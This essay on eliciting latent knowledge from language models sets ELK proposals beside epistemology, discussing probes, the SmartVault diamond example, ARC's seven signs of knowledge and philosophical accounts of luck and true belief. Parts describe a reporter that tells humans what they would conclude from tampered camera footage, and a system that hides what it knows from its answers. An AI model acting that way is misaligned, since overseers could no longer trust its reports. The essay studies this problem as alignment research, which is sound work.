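# Knowledge versus belief in eliciting latent knowledge from language models

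## Knowledge, belief and the problem of eliciting what a model knows

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows about the world when its users cannot observe or check it themselves. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) set out the problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center. "Latent" here means hidden from the person asking. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that the system itself may or may not observe the fact directly. Their example is a drone that streams its camera and laser measurements to an operator. Both have the same data, but the operator cannot interpret the raw laser points, so the drone may have a much better estimate of the shapes around it.

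The word "knowledge" raises more problems. One question is whether a language model knows a claim if the claim is true and a pattern of activity inside the model represents it as true. Friedl and colleagues use "knowledge" in its everyday sense and define the task as training a system to report its beliefs honestly. Christiano and colleagues list informal signs that a model knows something but give no formal definition. *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 100 philosophers and computer scientists in which the two groups preferred different definitions.

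*MechELK* (2026), a framework for reading knowledge out of language models, defines a model as having latent knowledge of an answer if, at some stage of its computation, some weighted sum of its internal numbers is higher for the right answer than for every wrong one. The definition does not depend on how the model came to be right. Taken literally, the condition is very easy to meet. For a yes/no question, such a weighted sum exists whenever the internal numbers for the two answers differ at all, and so does another that favours the wrong answer. The condition excludes almost nothing unless the same weights have to work across many questions.

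### Reading a model's internal state

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. It turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. Each layer updates each token's list based on the tokens before it. The model then uses the last token's final list to compute a probability for each possible next token. The numbers in between are the model's activations. An internal state here means a pattern in the activations that researchers take to represent a claim as true or false.

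To find such a pattern, researchers use a probe: a small classifier that they train on a model's activations, here to sort true statements from false ones. They collect statements whose truth they already know, feed them to the model, and record the activations *h* at the last token of each statement. A linear probe then computes

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

and treats p as the probability that the statement is true. Training adjusts only the weights w and the constant b, and leaves the language model as it was. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) describes an alternative by Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark, which separates the two groups using the difference between the average activations for true statements and for false ones.

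Probes can work very well on simple material. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested a linear probe and a small neural network on Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, using short statements about topics such as cities and animals. Given a random true statement and a random false one from that set, each probe scored the true one higher at least 96% of the time.

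Describing what the probe finds as a belief requires a further step. Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026) take it explicitly in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, interpreting their probe's three outputs (true, false and neither) as belief, disbelief and suspended belief. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) cites a stricter view from the philosophers Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein, who hold that an internal state should meet standards of accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use before anyone attributes a belief to the model. Use is the standard that a probe alone cannot establish, since a probe can pick up information that plays no part in what the model does.

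One reason to probe a model's activations instead of simply asking it questions is that its stated judgements can change with the phrasing of the prompt and the course of the conversation. This is partly why Dies and colleagues prefer probes. Another reason is that the activations may contain the right answer even when the model's output is wrong. *Split Personality Training* (2026) cites experiments in which Alex Mallen and Nora Belrose deliberately trained "quirky" models to make errors in certain contexts. Linear probes recovered correct answers from the activations even when the models answered incorrectly.

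How much a model's own activations add is less clear. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) trained probes to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, and compared a probe on that model's activations with one on a different model's activations for the same question. On factual questions that only one of the two models answered correctly, using the model's own activations gave an advantage of about 5%, but in mathematics it gave none. So a model's activations contain some information to elicit that another model's do not, at least about facts, but much of what a probe picks up may reflect how hard the question is for any model.

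### The SmartVault

Christiano and colleagues explain the problem with a story about a diamond. Its owner keeps it in the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and actuators that are too complicated for a person to operate, so an AI system operates them. The system's core is a predictor, which takes in the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and outputs the video that the camera would show next. The system searches through many sequences and carries out one whose predicted video looks good to a human judge.

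A video can look good even when the diamond is gone. Some action sequences let a thief swap the diamond for a fake, or tamper with the camera so that it keeps showing a diamond on its pedestal. Christiano and colleagues think installing more cameras is sensible, but a system that can find very complex plans may also find one that fools every camera at once.

The predictor, however, correctly predicted that the camera would show a diamond. Since this happened because someone tampered with the camera, the predictor presumably had to represent the tampering somewhere in its computation. This intuition underlies the research problem, and it is stronger for some predictors than for others. Christiano and colleagues work mostly with a simplified predictor that reasons over an explicit network of causes and effects, where the tampering has to appear. They accept that a real model would be messier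 and might rely on shortcuts and correlations.

Suppose, then, that the information is there. The owner adds a reporter, a component that turns the model's internal state into an answer for a human, and asks it: "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" To train the reporter, people label scenes simple enough for them to be sure of the answer. Two quite different reporters would do perfectly on such scenes:

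- A direct translator says what the model itself represents as true. The predictor might keep track of what is at every point in space, for instance, and the translator would look up where the diamond is and put that into the owner's terms.
- A human simulator says what a human observer would conclude from the video and the actions, whatever the model represents.

The translator and the simulator give different answers only when the tampering is too subtle for people to notice, which is also when the owner most needs the truth. The translator then answers "no" and the simulator "yes". Since the two behave identically on the training scenes, training does not favour the translator. If the human labellers make mistakes, training favours the simulator, which reproduces them. Friedl and colleagues have since formalised this worry as an impossibility theorem about training that relies only on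 feedback on behaviour. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) restates the worry for current models as the hypothesis that their internal features track the truth while their outputs suit what an evaluator can observe.

Most work on ELK is about how to obtain the translator. But even a perfect translator only reports what the model represents, regardless of how the model came to represent it. If the predictor represents the diamond as safe and is right tonight only by luck, the translator's "yes" accurately reports that representation and is true, but the owner would still be unwise to rely on it tomorrow.

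### What knowledge adds to being right

Philosophers have long asked how knowing something differs from merely being right about it. The traditional answer, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge*, is that a subject S knows that p if and only if p is true, S believes that p, and S is justified in believing that p. The truth condition is needed because nobody can know what is false. Belief here means outright belief, which is closer to being sure of a claim than to thinking it likely. The justification condition excludes guesses. If William flips a coin and feels sure, for no reason, that it will land tails, he does not know that it will, even if it does.

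Edmund Gettier's *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?* (1963) showed that these conditions are not enough. In the first of its two cases, Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. The president of the company has assured Smith that Jones will get it, and Smith has counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. From this Smith validly infers that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. In fact Smith will get the job, and he too has ten coins in his pocket, though he doesn't know it. His conclusion is true and he believes it on good evidence, but he does not know it, because the coins that make it true are his own, which he never counted.

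William and Smith are both right through epistemic luck, meaning that each is right by accident, given how he formed his belief. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Luck*, nearly all epistemologists agreed until this century that such luck rules out knowledge. They have not agreed on how to define it. Duncan Pritchard, one of the main writers on the topic, proposed in 2005 that a true belief is lucky if it would be false in most of the similar situations in which the person forms it in the same way. Other kinds of luck don't rule out knowledge. For example, someone who wins an encyclopedia in a raffle was lucky to get it, but still knows what they learned from it.

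Much of the theory of knowledge since Gettier has been a search for a condition that excludes the harmful kind of luck. Four candidates translate fairly naturally into questions about a model:

- Reliability: the process that produced the belief yields a high share of true beliefs over a given range of situations.
- Sensitivity: if the claim were false, the subject would not believe it by the same method.
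- Safety: the subject could not easily have formed a false belief by the same method.
- Aptness: the belief is true because of the believer's competence, and not by coincidence.

None of them is generally accepted as the missing ingredient, but they have begun to appear in work on language models. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) considers models that choose the right action but explain it wrongly, and counts their success as epistemic luck rather than apt performance in the philosopher Ernest Sosa's sense. That verdict seems too quick. A wrong explanation shows that the model describes its own computation badly, but the computation itself may still have been competent. Judging whether a model was lucky requires looking at how it arrived at the answer and what it would have represented had things been slightly different.

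### Four test cases

The four cases below differ in exactly those respects. In each, the claim is true and the model's internal state represents it as true, so a direct translator would answer correctly.

In **case A, the stable fact**, the model represents "Paris is in France" as true in every wording and context. This is an idealisation, and even beliefs about simple geography fall a little short of it. Dies and colleagues point out that a model may support "Oslo is in Norway" as strongly as the claim about Paris but also find "Oslo is in Sweden" plausible, which makes its belief about Oslo more fragile. They measured how often a belief survives when the model considers it together with another statement that it does not reject. In the median model, beliefs about the locations of cities survived 88% of the time on average, and beliefs about the uses of medicines 71%.

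**Case B, the lucky guess.** Someone asks whether an obscure village lies north of its county town. The model has learned nothing about the village, but its answers and its internal state both lean towards "yes" on questions of this form. The village does lie to the north, so "yes" is correct. If asked whether the village lies to the south, the model would also have leaned towards "yes" and been wrong. William's coin is the nearest human parallel, and it is debatable whether either case involves a real belief. Fierro and colleagues note that Crispin Sartwell, a philosopher who holds that knowledge is simply true belief, says that a guess is not a belief at all.

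**Case C, narrow recall.** The model gets a fact right only when the wording is close to the text it learned from. In an example from Fierro and colleagues, a model completes "The capital of Germany is" with Berlin, but completes "The city which is the capital of Germany is called" with Hamburg. This model would pass a common test in language-model research, which counts a fact as known if the model completes a single sentence correctly.

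Some evidence suggests that internal states can be narrow in the same way. Haller and colleagues made true and false statements look less like ordinary training text by adding typos, rearranging the word order or translating them into French and Spanish. In all four model families and all four sets of statements, the probes separated true from false less well as the text became more unusual for the model. The researchers trained new probes on the altered statements, so the decline does not come merely from using an old probe on unfamiliar text. Heavy typos may destroy some of the information in a sentence, though a decent translation should not. The ten models had between 1 and 70 billion parameters, and the results may not carry over to the largest models of 2026.

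**Case D, the jammed gauge.** A weather model answers questions about a remote station using the station's reports of temperature, rainfall and wind. The wind gauge has always worked, and the model has learned to rely on it. Then the gauge jams and reads "no wind" whatever the weather. The next day happens to be calm. The model represents the day as windless, which is true, and it would do so however one phrased the question, but it would also have done so in a gale.

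In the human counterpart, a man looks at a stopped clock just when it shows the right time. Bertrand Russell gave this case in 1948, and the OpenStax textbook chapter *Knowledge* retells it. Case D adapts an example from Friedl and colleagues, but gives the model no sign that anything is wrong. In their version, the model learns that the gauge has jammed. A capable model then stops repeating the reading and estimates the wind from the other measurements, or from how often the wind blows there.

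## What the Alignment Research Center meant by knowledge

The ELK report by Christiano, Cotra and Xu uses the word "knows" in its definition of success. When asked a question, a successfully trained model must not give an answer that it unambiguously "knows" to be worse than another. An appendix on the word's meaning lists seven informal signs of knowledge instead of a formal definition. Christiano, Cotra and Xu don't consider any of these signs necessary.

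### Working without a definition

Christiano and colleagues thought they could go ahead anyway because their research worked as a kind of game. A builder proposes a way to train a reporter, and a breaker tries to describe a predictor for which this training would produce a bad reporter, such as the human simulator. The breaker needs a case in which the predictor clearly knows the right answer and the reporter gives a different one. The breaker had found such a case for every proposal so far, so the researchers saw no need to settle the harder cases yet. They expected to have made significant progress by the time a proposal failed only where people could reasonably dispute what the model knew.

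A contest in early 2022 supports them up to a point, because the flaws in two kinds of proposal described below can be seen without a theory of knowledge. According to the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* (2022), the center received 197 proposals and gave prizes to 32 that got past all the counterexamples it had listed so far. It then grouped about 90% of the submissions by the counterexamples that defeat them. One group rewarded reporters for giving different answers about two worlds that look the same on camera, one with the diamond and one without. A reporter can do this by using the predictor's internal state as a source of random numbers and generating a story that fits the footage. Another proposal penalised reporters whose answers change sharply when the predictor's state changes only slightly. This fails for a predictor that stores facts as sentences, because inserting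 the word "not" changes the state slightly but greatly changes what it represents.

These cases are clear partly because the breaker can stipulate what happens inside the predictor. Nobody can do that for a trained language model, so real cases may be less clear. Christiano has also acknowledged that arguments that ELK is impossible often involve cases where it is uncertain whether the model knows. Abram Demski, another alignment researcher, suggests in *ELK Thought Dump* (2022) that solving the problem may require a definition of knowledge. That seems right, at least for anyone who wants to check whether a method has worked on a real model.

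### The seven signs

The signs are meant to apply when a model gives one answer although another is better. Together they strongly suggest that the model knew the other was better. In the tampered camera case, the owner asks whether the diamond is on the pedestal, and the reporter answers "yes" when the right answer is "no". Several of the signs refer to the loss, which is the number that training reduces. For the predictor, the loss measures how far its predicted video is from what the camera records.

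1. The question is unambiguously about something in the real world. Here it is about whether a particular stone is on a particular pedestal. By contrast, if an AI system makes a strawberry from scratch, it may be unclear whether the result counts as a strawberry, and Christiano and colleagues do not require a correct answer about that.
2. The two answers are very different. "Yes" and "no" clearly are. If the answers are estimates of a quantity, the gap between them has to be large compared with the uncertainty, so a dispute about whether the diamond had moved by a hair's breadth would not qualify.
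3. The fact has observable effects, which people roughly understand. The owner knows that a working camera would show the diamond and that a visitor could pick it up. The owner need not understand how the thief rigged the camera.
4. The model understands how people talk about the matter. It can predict what they would say about diamonds and cameras, even in hypothetical cases, and it would answer correctly about scenes that people can judge for themselves if doing so lowered its loss. A wrong answer is then not due to a misunderstanding of the question.
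5. The fact matters for the loss. With a working camera, a predictor that expects to see a diamond on an empty pedestal makes a costly mistake.
6. Some feature of the model's computation is robustly correlated with the fact, and this correlation is causally responsible for a lower loss. The feature might be a variable for the diamond's position, which the predictor keeps up to date and uses to work out the next frame.
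7. On this particular input, the model's output gets a significantly lower loss in the real world, where "no" is right, than it would in some counterfactual where "yes" is right. The difference has to come from the same feature.

The counterfactual clause at the end of the list is the hardest to apply to the camera. If the fake footage is perfect, the camera records the same video whether or not the diamond is still on the pedestal, and the predictor's output gets the same loss. The sign is therefore missing in the case that motivates the problem. It is present only if the theft leaves some trace in the video, such as a flicker that people overlook but the predictor has learned to predict.

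Since none of the signs is necessary, the predictor may still know that the diamond is gone. The owner could also ask whether someone has tampered with the camera. If the thief had taken the diamond without tampering, the camera would have shown an empty pedestal, and the predicted video would have been badly wrong. The clause therefore works for the question about tampering. That may be enough for Christiano and colleagues, who say elsewhere in the report that they are mainly interested in the causal history behind a reassuring picture.

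### Counterparts in the theory of knowledge

Matching Christiano and colleagues' list with conditions from epistemology is a matter of interpretation, because they do not present it as a theory of knowledge. Robust correlation resembles reliability. The requirement that the correlation cause the lower loss resembles being right for the right reason, which is the idea behind aptness. The counterfactual clause resembles sensitivity. Safety has no obvious counterpart, unless "robustly" is meant to cover it.

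None of these matches is exact. Christiano and colleagues do not say over what range of situations the correlation must hold, and without that range, calling it reliable means little. Their causal requirement explains why the model predicts well, whereas aptness would explain why a particular belief is true. The Alignment Research Center later pursued the causal idea with an approach to ELK that searches for the "reason" for particular correlations in a model's output.

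The counterfactual clause also differs from a sensitivity test, which lets the subject's belief change along with the facts. The clause holds the model's output fixed and measures how well that output would have fitted a different world.

Demski makes the link with epistemology explicit, and proposes that ELK use Robert Nozick's definition of knowledge. Nozick added two conditions to true belief: the subject would not believe the claim if it were false, and would believe it if it were true. Demski thinks that for ELK the word "would" should refer to conditional probabilities, not interventions. A predictor that has seen someone push over the first domino in a row, and knows that nothing will get in the way, surely knows that the last domino will fall. But if someone intervened to hold up the last domino, the predictor would still expect it to fall, and so would fail a test based on interventions.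 It would pass a test based on conditional probability, because in most situations where the last domino stays up, nobody has pushed the first one and the predictor expects nothing to fall. Christiano and colleagues refer only to "some kind of counterfactual", which allows both readings.

### The list applied to the four test cases

In all four test cases, the model represents the truth. Applying the list means imagining that a reporter still gives the false answer, and asking whether the signs would show that the model knew the true one.

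Case A, in which the model represents Paris as being in France whatever the wording, has all the signs. The correlation must be between a feature that represents a city's country and the actual countries of many cities. Nothing can be correlated with Paris's country alone, because it is the same in every training example.

The lucky guess in case B lacks a robust correlation with the fact, because the model leans towards "yes" wherever the village lies. It still meets the first half of the counterfactual clause by chance, since it fits a text that places the village north of the town better than one that places it to the south. A sensitivity test would exclude the guess directly, because the model would have made it wherever the village lay. The counterfactual clause excludes it only because the clause also requires the lower loss to come from a feature that is robustly correlated with the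 fact.

Case C, in which the model names Germany's capital correctly only when the wording is familiar, is harder to decide. Whether its internal feature is robustly correlated with the right capital depends on whether the range of situations includes paraphrases, and the list does not specify this. Christiano and colleagues would probably set such a case aside as borderline. Given Haller and colleagues' results on unusual text, that could mean setting aside many cases involving language models.

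In case D, the jammed gauge, the result depends on how training scores the model. If training compares the model's answers with separate measurements of the wind, all seven signs are present. The model's wind feature has followed the real wind throughout training, which has lowered the loss, and on the calm day "no wind" scores better than it would have in a gale. But by ordinary standards, the model does not know that the day is calm. Christiano and colleagues allow for this, since they can imagine a model that shows every sign without intuitively knowing the answer.

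If training instead compares the model's answers with the gauge itself, the counterfactual clause excludes the case, because the jammed gauge would have read "no wind" in a gale as well and the loss would have been the same. The clause excluded the perfect fake video for the same reason, since in both cases the sensor no longer depends on the fact. But intuitively the two cases are very different, because the SmartVault's predictor could work out the theft from the planned actions, while the weather model had no information about the wind that day except a broken gauge.

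### Knowledge as what lowers the loss

In a later exchange with Demski, Christiano said more briefly that a model knows the value of X only when it behaves differently depending on X in order to get a lower loss, but added that this was still not well defined. Part of the idea's appeal is that it limits what a reporter has to extract. A reporter might have to be far more complex than the predictor if the model's knowledge included everything anyone could infer from its internal state, but there is some hope that it can be simpler if that knowledge includes only what the predictor uses.

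One difficulty is that a false picture of the world can also lower the loss. Christiano and colleagues discuss a human overseer who thinks miasma, or bad air, causes flu. Suppose the predictor has this theory instead. It represents the air at a party as bad and correctly predicts that ten guests will fall ill. Its behaviour depends on whether the flu virus is present, and this dependence lowers its loss, so on Christiano's version it knows the virus is there. A direct translator, however, would report miasma. The definition identifies the fact that the model's behaviour depends on, but the model may represent that fact wrongly.

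The definition helps distinguish a language model's useful output from a false belief. *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022), an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, considers a model that continues a sentence about breaking a mirror with seven years of bad luck. The model has not made a mistake, because text about broken mirrors probably does continue that way. Information about how people write lowers the loss here, so the continuation is not evidence that the model believes the superstition.

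A true representation that never helps reduce the loss is a harder case. Once the camera shows a perfect fake, the diamond's location makes no difference to the video. The predictor may still represent the thief driving away with the diamond. On a strict reading, this does not count as knowledge, even though it is exactly what the owner wants to know.

One reply is that training rewards keeping track of hidden objects in general. Such objects often come back into view, so tracking them lowers the loss on average even if it makes no difference in this case. That is plausible, but relying on the wind gauge also lowers the loss on average, so by this standard the weather model would count as knowing that the day was calm. Judging each input separately rules out the weather model if training scores it against the gauge, but it also rules out the predictor's representation of the stolen diamond.

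### Flint's failed definitions

Alex Flint, an independent researcher, ran into a similar difficulty earlier in 2021. In *Problems facing a correspondence theory of knowledge* (2021), Flint wanted a way to tell from a system's internals whether it was accumulating knowledge, since a deceptive system could conceal this in its answers. One example was a robot vacuum cleaner that turns out to have built a model of human psychology. The definition had to apply to any physical region, without assuming that the region contained an agent or a computer. Flint's series of posts, *The accumulation of knowledge* (2021), rejects four candidates:

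- Resemblance: a region accumulates knowledge as it comes to look more like the world, as a paper map does. But a map in a computer's memory looks nothing like the coastline.
- Mutual information, which measures how far the state of one thing narrows down the state of another. Light from the Earth leaves tiny marks on a rock in orbit, so the rock has enormous mutual information with human affairs, but it does not know anything about them.
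- Mutual information between the digital states of a system and the physical world. A computer that merely records everything would then have more knowledge than a person who forgets the details but can build models and act on them.
- Effective action: a system accumulates knowledge as its actions become more finely tuned to its particular environment. But a ship might chart a coastline and sink before anyone uses the map. Knowledge seems to have accumulated on board although no action ever depended on it.

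The rock is an extreme case of the problem with probes, which can pick up information that the model itself does not use.

Effective action comes closest to Christiano's version. In *Knowledge is not just precipitation of action* (2021), Flint develops the idea with a go-kart that uses a camera to plan its turns. If someone swaps a right turn for a left turn just as the kart enters it, the kart has partly committed to turning right, so it handles the left turn worse than if it had approached it normally. A simpler kart drives straight until it bumps into a wall and then corrects its course. The swap makes no difference to that kart, even if it also records everything its sensors pick up. Flint proposed measuring knowledge by how much such a swap harms performance. The counterfactual clause has much the same form, since it keeps the model's output fixed, changes the world, and compares the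 results.

Flint also observed that this kind of knowledge helps a system only in certain kinds of world. Someone who learns to use a search engine does better in the actual world, but would do worse in a world where search engines gave false information. The weather model likewise depends on a working gauge.

The sunken ship is a counterexample to Christiano's version too, if nothing on board ever affected a loss. Flint thought this mattered in practice, because a vacuum cleaner's model of human psychology would be a concern whether or not the machine had acted on it. Charlie Steiner, commenting on Flint's post, suggested that people regard the ship's map as knowledge because they expect someone could read it. On that view, knowledge would be information that a system or its users could use, even if they never do. This would include the ship's map and the predictor's representation of the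 stolen diamond. The definition would also need to limit the effort involved, since with enough effort someone could infer human affairs from the rock. The weather model would still count as knowing that the day was calm, because its representation would be as easy to use as one based on a working gauge.

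## Whether true belief is enough

The simplest account of knowledge is that it is just true belief. Crispin Sartwell defended this account in *Knowledge Is Merely True Belief* (1991) and *Why Knowledge Is Merely True Belief* (1992). If Sartwell is right, a direct translator that reports a model's true beliefs is reporting its knowledge, and ELK needs no further condition. Few philosophers agree, but his replies to the obvious objections rest on a demanding view of belief, and researchers have since applied a version of that view to language models.

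### Sartwell's argument

The main argument starts from the purpose of inquiry. Someone who investigates a particular question wants to know the answer, and evidence and good reasoning matter because they lead to the truth. Sartwell argues that if they are only a means to the goal, they do not belong in a description of it, which leaves true belief. If justification were also worth having for its own sake, he argues, inquiry would have two goals that can conflict, which would make the concept of knowledge incoherent.

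Neither step is convincing. Le Morvan (2007), in *Epistemic means and ends*, points out that something can be both a means to a goal and part of it, as close friendships are on some views of the good life. Saying that justification is only a means to knowledge therefore assumes the conclusion. Aikin (2010), in *‘Knowledge Is True Belief’ Rebutted*, addresses the two goals by comparing knowing with being a good sport, which requires both playing well and playing by the rules. The two requirements sometimes conflict, but the idea of a good sport still makes sense.

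Sartwell also gives examples of people who seem to know something without justification. In one, a person struggling with a mathematical problem suddenly sees the solution but not the proof. In another, a parent correctly believes that a son accused of murder is innocent, despite mounting evidence against him. Aikin agrees that the mathematician knows the solution, but thinks her training supports her belief even if she cannot yet explain how. Aikin thinks the parent does not know that the son is innocent, though sympathetic friends might not challenge a claim to know it.

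Alvin Goldman has defended a weaker position, that "know" means true belief in one ordinary sense of the word. For example, a teacher may say that a student knows an answer without asking what the student bases it on. *Goldman on Knowledge as True Belief* argues that the teacher probably assumes the student has some reason. The same assumption is easy to make about a language model that passes a test, but it is less safe, since the model may have the right answer for only one wording of the question.

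### Why a guess is not a belief

The obvious objection to Sartwell is that "lucky guesses do not constitute factual knowledge", in the words of the philosopher Marshall Swain, quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Sartwell can accept this, because he does not count a guess as a belief. Kelp's *A Minimalist Approach to Epistemology* (2007) explains that Sartwell requires a belief to fit into a web of other beliefs, to involve serious commitment, and to come with further knowledge.

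This relies on the definition of belief, rather than the definition of knowledge, to exclude lucky guesses, and it cannot exclude all of them. Aikin describes a gambler, Carl, who loves the number three and bets his house on it in a game of Keno. Carl is fully convinced that three will win, and it does, but he did not know that it would. Sartwell might say that Carl's conviction is too loosely connected to his other beliefs to count as a belief.

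That reply does not work for one of Kelp's cases. Someone believes that a friend's lottery ticket, which has a 1 in 13,983,816 chance of winning the jackpot, will not win it. The belief fits with everything else they believe about lotteries, they would bet heavily on it, and the ticket does lose. Most people would still hesitate to say that they knew this before the draw. Kelp also discusses a driver who sees a barn and believes it is one, without realising that every other "barn" in the area is a façade. If the driver's state does not count as a belief, people have hardly any beliefs about what they see.

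### Sartwell's view applied to language models

Fierro and colleagues turn the view into three conditions for a model to believe a claim in the demanding sense:

1. The model has high confidence in the claim compared with the alternatives.
2. It believes everything that follows logically from the claim.
3. It believes nothing that implies the claim is false.

If the claim is also true, the model knows it. Fierro and colleagues applied this test to Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using the claim that platypuses are mammals. The model answered that platypuses are mammals and have fur, but also that mammals do not lay eggs and that platypuses do. The last two answers together imply that platypuses are not mammals, so the model fails the third condition.

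That verdict seems harsh. In ordinary English, "mammals do not lay eggs" allows exceptions, so someone can accept it while knowing that platypuses lay eggs. When the researchers asked for a step-by-step explanation, the model said that platypuses are mammals although they lack some of the usual features. The second condition is also impossible to check in full, because any claim has infinitely many consequences. Fierro and colleagues recommend testing a large sample of them.

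The conditions exclude some luck. In case B, the model leans towards "yes" both when asked if the village is north of the town and when asked if it is south. If these leanings count as high confidence, the model contradicts itself. In case C, it contradicts itself about Germany's capital. But guesses can also be consistent. A model that placed every obscure village north of its county town, however the question was worded, could meet all three conditions for the villages that happen to be north. The weather model in case D could meet them too.

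### Five definitions and a survey

Fierro and colleagues adapted four other definitions of knowledge. They asked 105 people how much they agreed with a plain-language version of each, on a scale from 1 to 5. About half the respondents were philosophers and just over a third were computer scientists. In the table, "agreed" means a score of 4 or 5, and "disagreed" means 1 or 2.

| Definition, and the philosopher credited | When a model knows a claim | Philosophers | Computer scientists |
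|---|---|---|---|
| True belief (Crispin Sartwell) | The claim is true and the model believes it in the demanding sense | 49% disagreed | 52% agreed |
| Justified true belief (Robert Nozick) | The claim is true, the model believes it, and people can partly interpret how the model reached it | 47% agreed, 34% disagreed | 57% agreed |
| Knowledge as a basic concept (Timothy Williamson) | The model's "knowledge bank" includes the claim | 84% disagreed | 57% disagreed |
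| Intellectual virtue (Linda Zagzebski) | The claim is true, the model believes it, and only truthfulness motivates the belief | 62% agreed | 57% agreed |
| Correct predictions (J. L. Austin) | The model probably has true beliefs, in the demanding sense, about the claim and its relevant consequences | 60% disagreed | 31% agreed, 36% disagreed |

Fierro and colleagues conclude that Llama-3 knows the platypus is a mammal on the justified-true-belief and correct-predictions definitions, but not on Sartwell's. The survey is less informative about Sartwell's view, because respondents read a version without the requirement to believe everything that follows from what one believes. The groups were also small, so the gap between 57% and 52% among the about 38 computer scientists amounts to two people.

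The two groups differed more clearly on whether language models know anything now. Among computer scientists, 34% said yes and 31% said no, while 11% of philosophers said yes and 54% said no. Larger shares of both groups, 55% of computer scientists and 24% of philosophers, thought models could know things in theory. The philosophers' doubts seem to be mostly about language models, since only 22% denied that non-human entities can know things.

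Fierro and colleagues mistakenly credit the definition of knowledge as justified true belief to Nozick, and describe Gettier's 1963 paper as a challenge to it. Nozick did not publish an account of knowledge until 1981, and his account does not require justification. Including that account would have added a sensitivity condition to their five definitions, none of which is a condition of reliability, sensitivity or safety.

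The virtue definition comes closest to excluding luck. Zagzebski requires that a person reach the truth because of an intellectually virtuous act. In one of her examples, a judge follows an impeccable procedure but condemns an innocent man on fabricated evidence. Someone then secretly swaps him for the real killer, so the judge sentences the right man. The version for language models drops the word "because" and requires only that the belief be true and that truthfulness alone motivate it. The judge's belief that the man in the dock is the killer meets both conditions, even though it is true only by accident.

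### Four standards for belief

Fierro and colleagues' basic notion of belief is simply high confidence. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, say more about what makes an internal state a belief. They propose four standards, each of which a state can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- **Accuracy:** what a probe reads from the model is mostly right on questions where the model should have true beliefs.
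- **Coherence:** the states are roughly consistent with one another, stay the same when the wording changes, and extend to combined claims such as "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author".
- **Uniformity:** the same way of reading the states works across different subjects.
- **Use:** the model relies on the states to produce its output. To test this, researchers can alter a state and see whether the model's answers get worse.

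Herrmann and Levinstein argue that neither accuracy nor coherence is enough alone. They had earlier tested probes that Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained for accuracy. On a set of common facts, adding negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France" reduced the probes' accuracy from over 80% to between 40% and 60%. A probe trained only for coherence might find what most Westerners believe instead of what is true, because the two are roughly equally consistent.

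Some current models seem to do fairly well on all four standards. In *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, Mendozza and Søgaard (2026) found high accuracy in large models and moderate coherence. Altering activations along the direction found by a probe reliably changed the models' behavior, and probes trained on diverse data found a direction that was consistent across subjects. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) instead treats a belief as a hidden quantity whose value should predict the model's answers to many related questions. That would help establish that a model has a belief, but a belief that is true by luck could predict the answers just as well.

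Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring beliefs to be reasonable given the model's evidence, which would have added something like a justification requirement. They preferred accuracy because it is easier to test and because true beliefs help explain a model's success. But accuracy is a property of a whole set of beliefs, and a set can be fairly accurate even if many of its true beliefs are true by luck.

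Suppose a model's internal states are right on 600 of 1,000 yes/no questions. It tracks the truth on 200 of them and guesses on the other 800, getting half of those right. Then 400 of its 600 correct states, or two thirds, are lucky. More generally, if a model is right on a share *a* of the questions, and all its errors come from guesses that are right half the time, the lucky share of its correct states is

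(1 − *a*) / *a*

because there are as many lucky guesses as wrong ones. At 90% accuracy, the share falls to 11%. But accuracy alone does not reveal how many correct states are lucky. A model that had properly learned 600 of the answers and picked up common misconceptions about the other 400 would also score 600, without any luck.

Testing coherence helps only with some kinds of guessing. Imagine putting each question to the model in an opposite form as well, and discarding every pair of contradictory answers:

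- If the model leans towards "yes" whenever it guesses, it contradicts itself on all 800 guesses, and only the 200 well-founded states remain.
- If it guesses afresh each time, half of the 800 pairs are consistent by chance. Half of those are right, which leaves 200 lucky states alongside the 200 well-founded ones.
- If it makes the same guess in both forms, all 400 lucky states remain.

Uniformity and use do not solve the problem either. The same probe may read lucky and well-founded beliefs equally well, and a model can rely on both in its answers. Herrmann and Levinstein make a more promising suggestion in a footnote, which is to include claims that no model could reasonably believe, such as that the Milky Way has an even number of stars. If a probe reads confident belief in many such claims, its readings probably include guesses. This would not detect the problem with the jammed gauge,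 because the model has good grounds for its confidence.

### Knowledge without belief

A definition of belief that excluded every guess might also exclude some knowledge. In 1966, the philosopher Colin Radford argued that a person can know something without believing it. In his example, a man who thinks he knows no English history correctly answers that Queen Elizabeth I died in 1603. The man thinks he is guessing, but he once learned the date and has never quite forgotten it. Radford concluded that the man knows the date but does not believe it.

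Most philosophers reject this conclusion. *Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) describes the principle that "to know is to believe" as almost universally accepted. Zagzebski, in *What is Knowledge*, reaches the same principle from Augustine's definition of believing as thinking with assent. Anyone who knows a claim takes it to be true, and so assents to it. On this view, the man either believes the date without realising it or does not know it.

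The first option seems more plausible, since his answer comes from something he learned. But if it is right, belief doesn't require confidence or serious commitment, and conditions strict enough to exclude guesses, like Sartwell's or Fierro and colleagues', may also exclude his belief.

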